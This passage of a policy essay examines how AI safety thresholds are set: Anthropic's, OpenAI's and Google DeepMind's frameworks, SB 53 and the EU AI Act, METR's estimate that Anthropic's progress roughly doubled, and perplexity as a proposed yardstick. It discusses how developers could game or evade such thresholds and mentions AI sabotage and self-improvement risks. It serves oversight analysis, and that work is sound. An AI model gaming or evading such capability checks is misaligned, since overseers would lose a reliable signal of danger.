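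Forecasts have also changed quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that makes human software engineers dispensable moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 was likely. The panel answered in the spring, before the evidence that caused the later shift, so timing probably explains some of the gap between its forecasts and those from November.

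The biggest cause of that shift was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their most aggressive earlier model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. Their methods gave median dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several relied on the same assessment or on Anthropic's own data, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. METR also would not have been surprised if total progress were only 1.3 times its old pace. If AI caused the same 80% of that acceleration, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2. The 2027 date is a serious forecast, but it depends heavily on one uncertain measurement at one company.

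Past accuracy gives some reason to move the panel's dates earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. In the panel's own survey, the median forecasts for the longest software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours, and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. But forecasters who underestimated progress on software tests may not be underestimating how soon AI will do every office job, so this record is a stronger reason to move dates earlier for research targets than for economic ones.

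Conditional questions separate beliefs from targets more directly. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, under several hypothetical conditions. If two people imagine the same advance in AI research but predict different effects on the economy, they disagree about what research ability leads to, regardless of how each defines AGI.

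## How safety thresholds are set in practice

Some forecasters use economic targets, but companies and governments hardly ever use one to decide when an AI system needs stronger safeguards. Their rules are based on specific dangerous abilities, the computing power used to train a model, or the size of the developer. The objection's fourth premise therefore holds for some forecasts but mostly fails for safety thresholds.

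### What the current rules count

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has four capability thresholds, two of which concern weapons. An AI system crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

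Anthropic puts the number of these experts in the hundreds. At the average pay of a US medical scientist, 500 of them would earn a total of $58 million a year, or about 0.0005% of US wages. An AI system that replaced them would not noticeably change a wage-weighted score.

Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage their work in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely. The last covers AI that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests for this only in AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than the other fields.

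Cyber offense has no threshold of its own in this policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the omission odd but grants that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify for one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, AI self-improvement and cybersecurity. Because it includes cybersecurity, OpenAI had to decide whether Astra had reached the Critical level. One way to reach Critical for self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since August 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

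The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets safety thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model reaches one of the AI research thresholds if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

The laws are less specific. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, let developers choose their own capability thresholds. Both place the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) also define their own risk levels, but must do so for four named dangers. The EU's AI Act presumes a model is risky enough to need this treatment if its training took more than 10^25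 operations.

| Rules | Dangers with their own limit | Where money comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weapons, sabotage by AI, AI research | Cost of replacing its researchers |
| OpenAI | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Size of the damage |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research | Cost of replacing a research team |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Chosen by the developer | Developer's revenue, size of the damage |
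| EU code of practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Not in the limits |

None of these rules uses wage shares. Anthropic's cost test is whether AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost. It gives no weight to work outside that small occupation.

The nearest thing to an economic trigger is in the EU's AI Act. Regulators deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk can consider its reach, and they presume a large effect on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users. But a model could have that many users without being able to do most of their work.

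### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The best-known agreement that depends on a definition of AGI is the commercial contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft's original license, from 2019, did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

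This test is an even worse measure of danger than the charter's "economically valuable work". A company could pass it by selling many subscriptions to a fairly safe assistant. A company that had a system capable of designing a pandemic or replacing its research staff, but didn't release it, might earn nothing from it and fail the test.

Under new terms that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to in October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verifies such a claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods will last until then or until 2030, whichever comes first, and its rights to models and products will last until 2032.

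OpenAI and Microsoft removed the most valuable part of this arrangement in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how far the technology advances. While the clause lasted, a poor definition of AGI could have sent billions of dollars to the wrong company, but the definition didn't determine when a model needed safeguards.

OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI. This is the one prominent safety pledge with an economic trigger, meaning that it depends on what AI can do in the whole economy. Anthropic makes a similar promise, but its trigger depends on what AI can do inside one company. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it commits to delay development until it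 can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

### How Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has revised it four times since, according to its change log and version history.

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically speeding up effective scaling |
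| February 2026 | AI that packs two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | A doubled rate of progress in AI capabilities overall, as opposed to doubled productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | The same doubling, if the trend also seems likely to bring still more acceleration |

Under the current wording, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it can replace all its researchers with AI at competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling. Third, the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

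Anthropic added the last condition to settle a question raised in discussion. If AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace as ideas got harder to find, but AI tools kept it steady, AI would have doubled the rate of progress without meeting the threshold. Anthropic reasons that if the two effects kept canceling out, progress would continue at the same rate and never run away. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect a runaway loop, but the threshold would miss a company in that position, even though it would depend heavily on AI for its research.

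Doubling the rate of AI progress can require algorithms to improve three times as fast. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the earlier rate (3 × 3 × 3).

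Cotra uses similar reasoning to estimate how much faster researchers must work. If researchers and computing power for experiments matter equally, and one can replace the other with an elasticity of 1, research labor must multiply by the square of the factor by which research output grows, so tripling output takes nine times the labor. Allowing for a smaller increase in output, Cotra gets a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner.

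The answer depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.7, the value Erdil and Barnett used in their argument about the compute bottleneck, tripling research output would take about 26 times the labor. Either Anthropic's researchers have had an extraordinary amount of help, or experiments limit progress less than that value implies, or AI hasn't doubled progress.

In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

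### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

Anthropic had trouble applying the threshold well before it announced that a model had crossed it. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two levels, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. METR reviewed the evidence that Anthropic published that month and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

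*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on the site ai.rud.is (2026), notes that Anthropic kept its rating of "low" for the risk from automated research, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models already scored so well on these more objective tests that the tests could no longer show improvement. Axios (2026) adds in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company saw signs of acceleration.

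The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put that acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic considered this more likely to be too high than too low but still found it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2.

METR read the private version and published two reviews on November 5. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own leading indicators, and thought "about 2" would have informed the public better than "less than 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations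 still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

The other review was the broader investigation that estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. Partway through the review, Anthropic canceled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

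Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to describe the same issue to investors.

| Date | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
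| November 10 | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected |

The November 9 statement comes from the safety report on Mythos 5.2, and the others come from successive versions of the share prospectus. Anthropic announced the crossing in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Zinner compared the versions and found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

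The last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's direction. The policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it expects, which makes sense because benchmark scores reflect research that has already happened, and a company that waited for them would respond months late. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also kept METR from publishing its forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check the basis of the decision.

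### Why the same evidence supports opposite answers

Cotra concluded from METR's report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That follows if one compares the current pace with the old one and asks whether AI caused much of the difference. The policy is stricter, however, because it also requires comparing the current pace with what Anthropic would expect today without AI.

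Call the old pace 1 and the current pace 2. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the increase to AI, so without AI the pace today would be 1.2. The current pace is 1.67 times that, which is less than double. With the same 80% share, the pace would have to reach 2.67 times the old one to pass:

2.67 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 1.67) ≈ 2

METR would not have been surprised by a pace as high as 3 or as low as 1.3, so its evidence is consistent with Anthropic having passed both comparisons or neither.

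The measured increase also depends on the starting period. Brinsa points out that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which may make the later increase look larger than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the index rose by 10 points a year in METR's comparison period, by 13 in Anthropic's fastest period without much AI help, and by 20 today. Progress is now twice as fast as in METR's comparison period, but only 54% faster than in Anthropic's fastest period without much AI help.

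More data would narrow only some of these ranges. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimates rose over six weeks from at least 1.5 to about 1.7, and then to 1.9 when METR included unreleased models. Even perfect benchmark scores would not show how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, because nobody can run the company a second time without it.

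A threshold this hard to measure gives the company that sets it a lot of discretion. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the threshold, and it revised the wording in July, one week before the date its August report covered. Mowshowitz no longer takes such documents literally. He expects a company to change a threshold that a harmless-looking model has crossed, and to act cautiously about an obviously dangerous model that hasn't technically crossed one. The July revision looks more like an honest clarification than an attempt to avoid the threshold, since Anthropic announced four months later that it had met it. But a company under more commercial pressure could use the same discretion to avoid a threshold.

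OpenAI's threshold is also much higher than Anthropic's. A company that doubled its pace would roughly meet Anthropic's standard for dramatic acceleration, while OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a fivefold increase. If METR's central estimate had been for OpenAI instead, that part of OpenAI's framework would not have applied.

Anthropic's policy suggests that it may be sensible to add early-warning thresholds that are lower or easier to measure and that require milder safeguards. With a limit of 1.5, METR's main analysis would have given a fairly clear answer, since 1.5 is the bottom of its confidence interval. But other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks put the figure as low as 1.1, so the answer would still have been uncertain.

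In response to a crossing, Anthropic plans to conduct ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development, systematically check its models' behavior, and publish risk reports with outside review. It had already launched the security projects by April. It does not promise to stop training. Some duties apply only when a particular model crosses the threshold. Anthropic based its determination on models it had not yet built, so it is unclear whether those duties have begun.

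### Averages and separate limits

Existing company safety frameworks set a separate limit for each ability and trigger a response when a system passes any of them. A safety rule could instead average the abilities, weighting them by wages or by how dangerous they are.

System A from the discussion of wage shares can do all work except that of the seven occupations closest to AI research, biology and cyber offense, and system B can do only the work of those seven. Suppose the strategic average gives half its weight to the three fields, in equal parts, and spreads the other half over all other work in proportion to wages. Suppose also that the separate limits are set at 80% of the work in each field.

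| System | Wage-weighted average | Strategic average | Separate limits passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.4% | 50% | None |
| B | 0.6% | 50% | Three |
| Can do only AI research | 0.05% | 16.7% | One |
| Can do 60% of every job | 60% | 60% | None |

The strategic average raises B's score greatly but still ranks B below a mediocre system that can do 60% of every job. A threshold of 55% would therefore require safeguards for the mediocre system and none for B. A threshold of 16% would cover a system that has mastered AI research alone, but it would also cover one that can do a sixth of every job.

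No choice of weights solves this problem. For mastery of one field to trigger action by itself, that field's weight must be at least as large as the threshold. Weights add up to 1, so if mastery of any one of three fields must be enough, the threshold can't be higher than one third. Any system that can do a third of the work in every field will then trigger action too. Averages let weakness in one ability offset strength in another, which is reasonable when estimating economic value. It makes little sense when assessing danger, because being bad at accounting doesn't reduce a model's ability to help start a pandemic.

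A general capability index can miss most of a change that matters for AI research, as Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 shows on a small scale. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

Using separate limits raises the chance of a false alarm. If four tests each had a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that year would be 34%. Each limit also needs its own test, and Anthropic's experience shows how difficult even one test can be.

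Separate limits also miss dangers that nobody has listed. In the table, A crosses none of the limits, although it could replace nearly every worker in the economy and expose people to the risks that come from breadth. A rule could cover A by adding a limit for broad automation, such as a wage-weighted score of 50%. A would then cross one limit and B three, and both would trigger action. The wage-weighted score does no harm in this design because a low score can't cancel out a warning from another test.

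Unlike all three designs, compute thresholds such as those in SB 53 depend on how much computing power was used to train a model. They would cover both A and B if training each took enough. These thresholds are easy to check and hard to dispute, but they identify which models deserve attention without measuring what those models can do.

### Who would choose the weights

An advantage of weighting by wages is that no AI company can choose the weights. Millions of employers and workers determine wages, and a government agency publishes them. Someone would have to choose strategic weights without a market price or official statistic to consult. If biology got 20% of the weight and cyber offense 10%, a company with a strong hacking model would have reason to argue that 10% was too much, and the experts who could answer that argument often work for AI companies.

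Separate limits also require choices about which dangers to list and how high to set each limit. Companies currently make most of these choices, and they disagree. OpenAI lists cyberattacks and Anthropic does not, and Google DeepMind is the only one of the three with a limit for manipulation. But people outside the company can argue about a limit more easily than about a weight in a danger score. Hardly anyone can say whether biology deserves 17% or 25% of the score, but a legislator can have an opinion on whether the public should be able to use a model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon.

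Legislators could set the limits themselves, as they already do for computing power, but laws change slowly, and Anthropic revised its AI research threshold three times in the first seven months of 2026. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case for their systems and whether that case is good enough. Third parties could revise the limits more often than a legislature and would gain less from lax ones than a company would.

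### Perplexity as a general yardstick

The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had suggested in November 2026 that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a single measure that would not require choosing particular occupations or dangers.

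Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability to the word or piece of a word that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words each time. Lower perplexity is better. The measure takes little compute and changes smoothly as models improve, and a company can calculate it during training, before anyone uses the model.

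But perplexity is also an average, with each subject weighted by its share of the test text. If 0.5% of the text concerns AI research, biology and cyber offense, and a model's perplexity on that part falls by half, its overall perplexity falls by only about 0.35%. The average therefore hides a dangerous specialty that makes up little of the text, just as a wage-weighted average hides one that earns a small share of wages. A and B could have quite different scores, but mostly because of how much people write about each kind of work.

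Perplexity is also an awkward measure of how far AI exceeds people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that even small models of that time predicted text better than people did. Those models were far worse than people at most jobs, so better-than-human perplexity is weak evidence of what a model can do.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Companies now improve their models a great deal through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and these gains may not improve how well it predicts text. Kaplan also warned that companies could easily game the measure, for instance by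 holding back a model's text prediction while making it a better programmer or hacker.

Kaplan's third criticism is about incentives. If companies had to stop or add safeguards once their models reached a certain perplexity, they would shift effort to reinforcement learning, where progress would not count toward the limit. Models could then become more dangerous while their official scores stayed the same. A wage-weighted limit would create a similar incentive, since a company could stay under it by specializing its models in AI research instead of office work.
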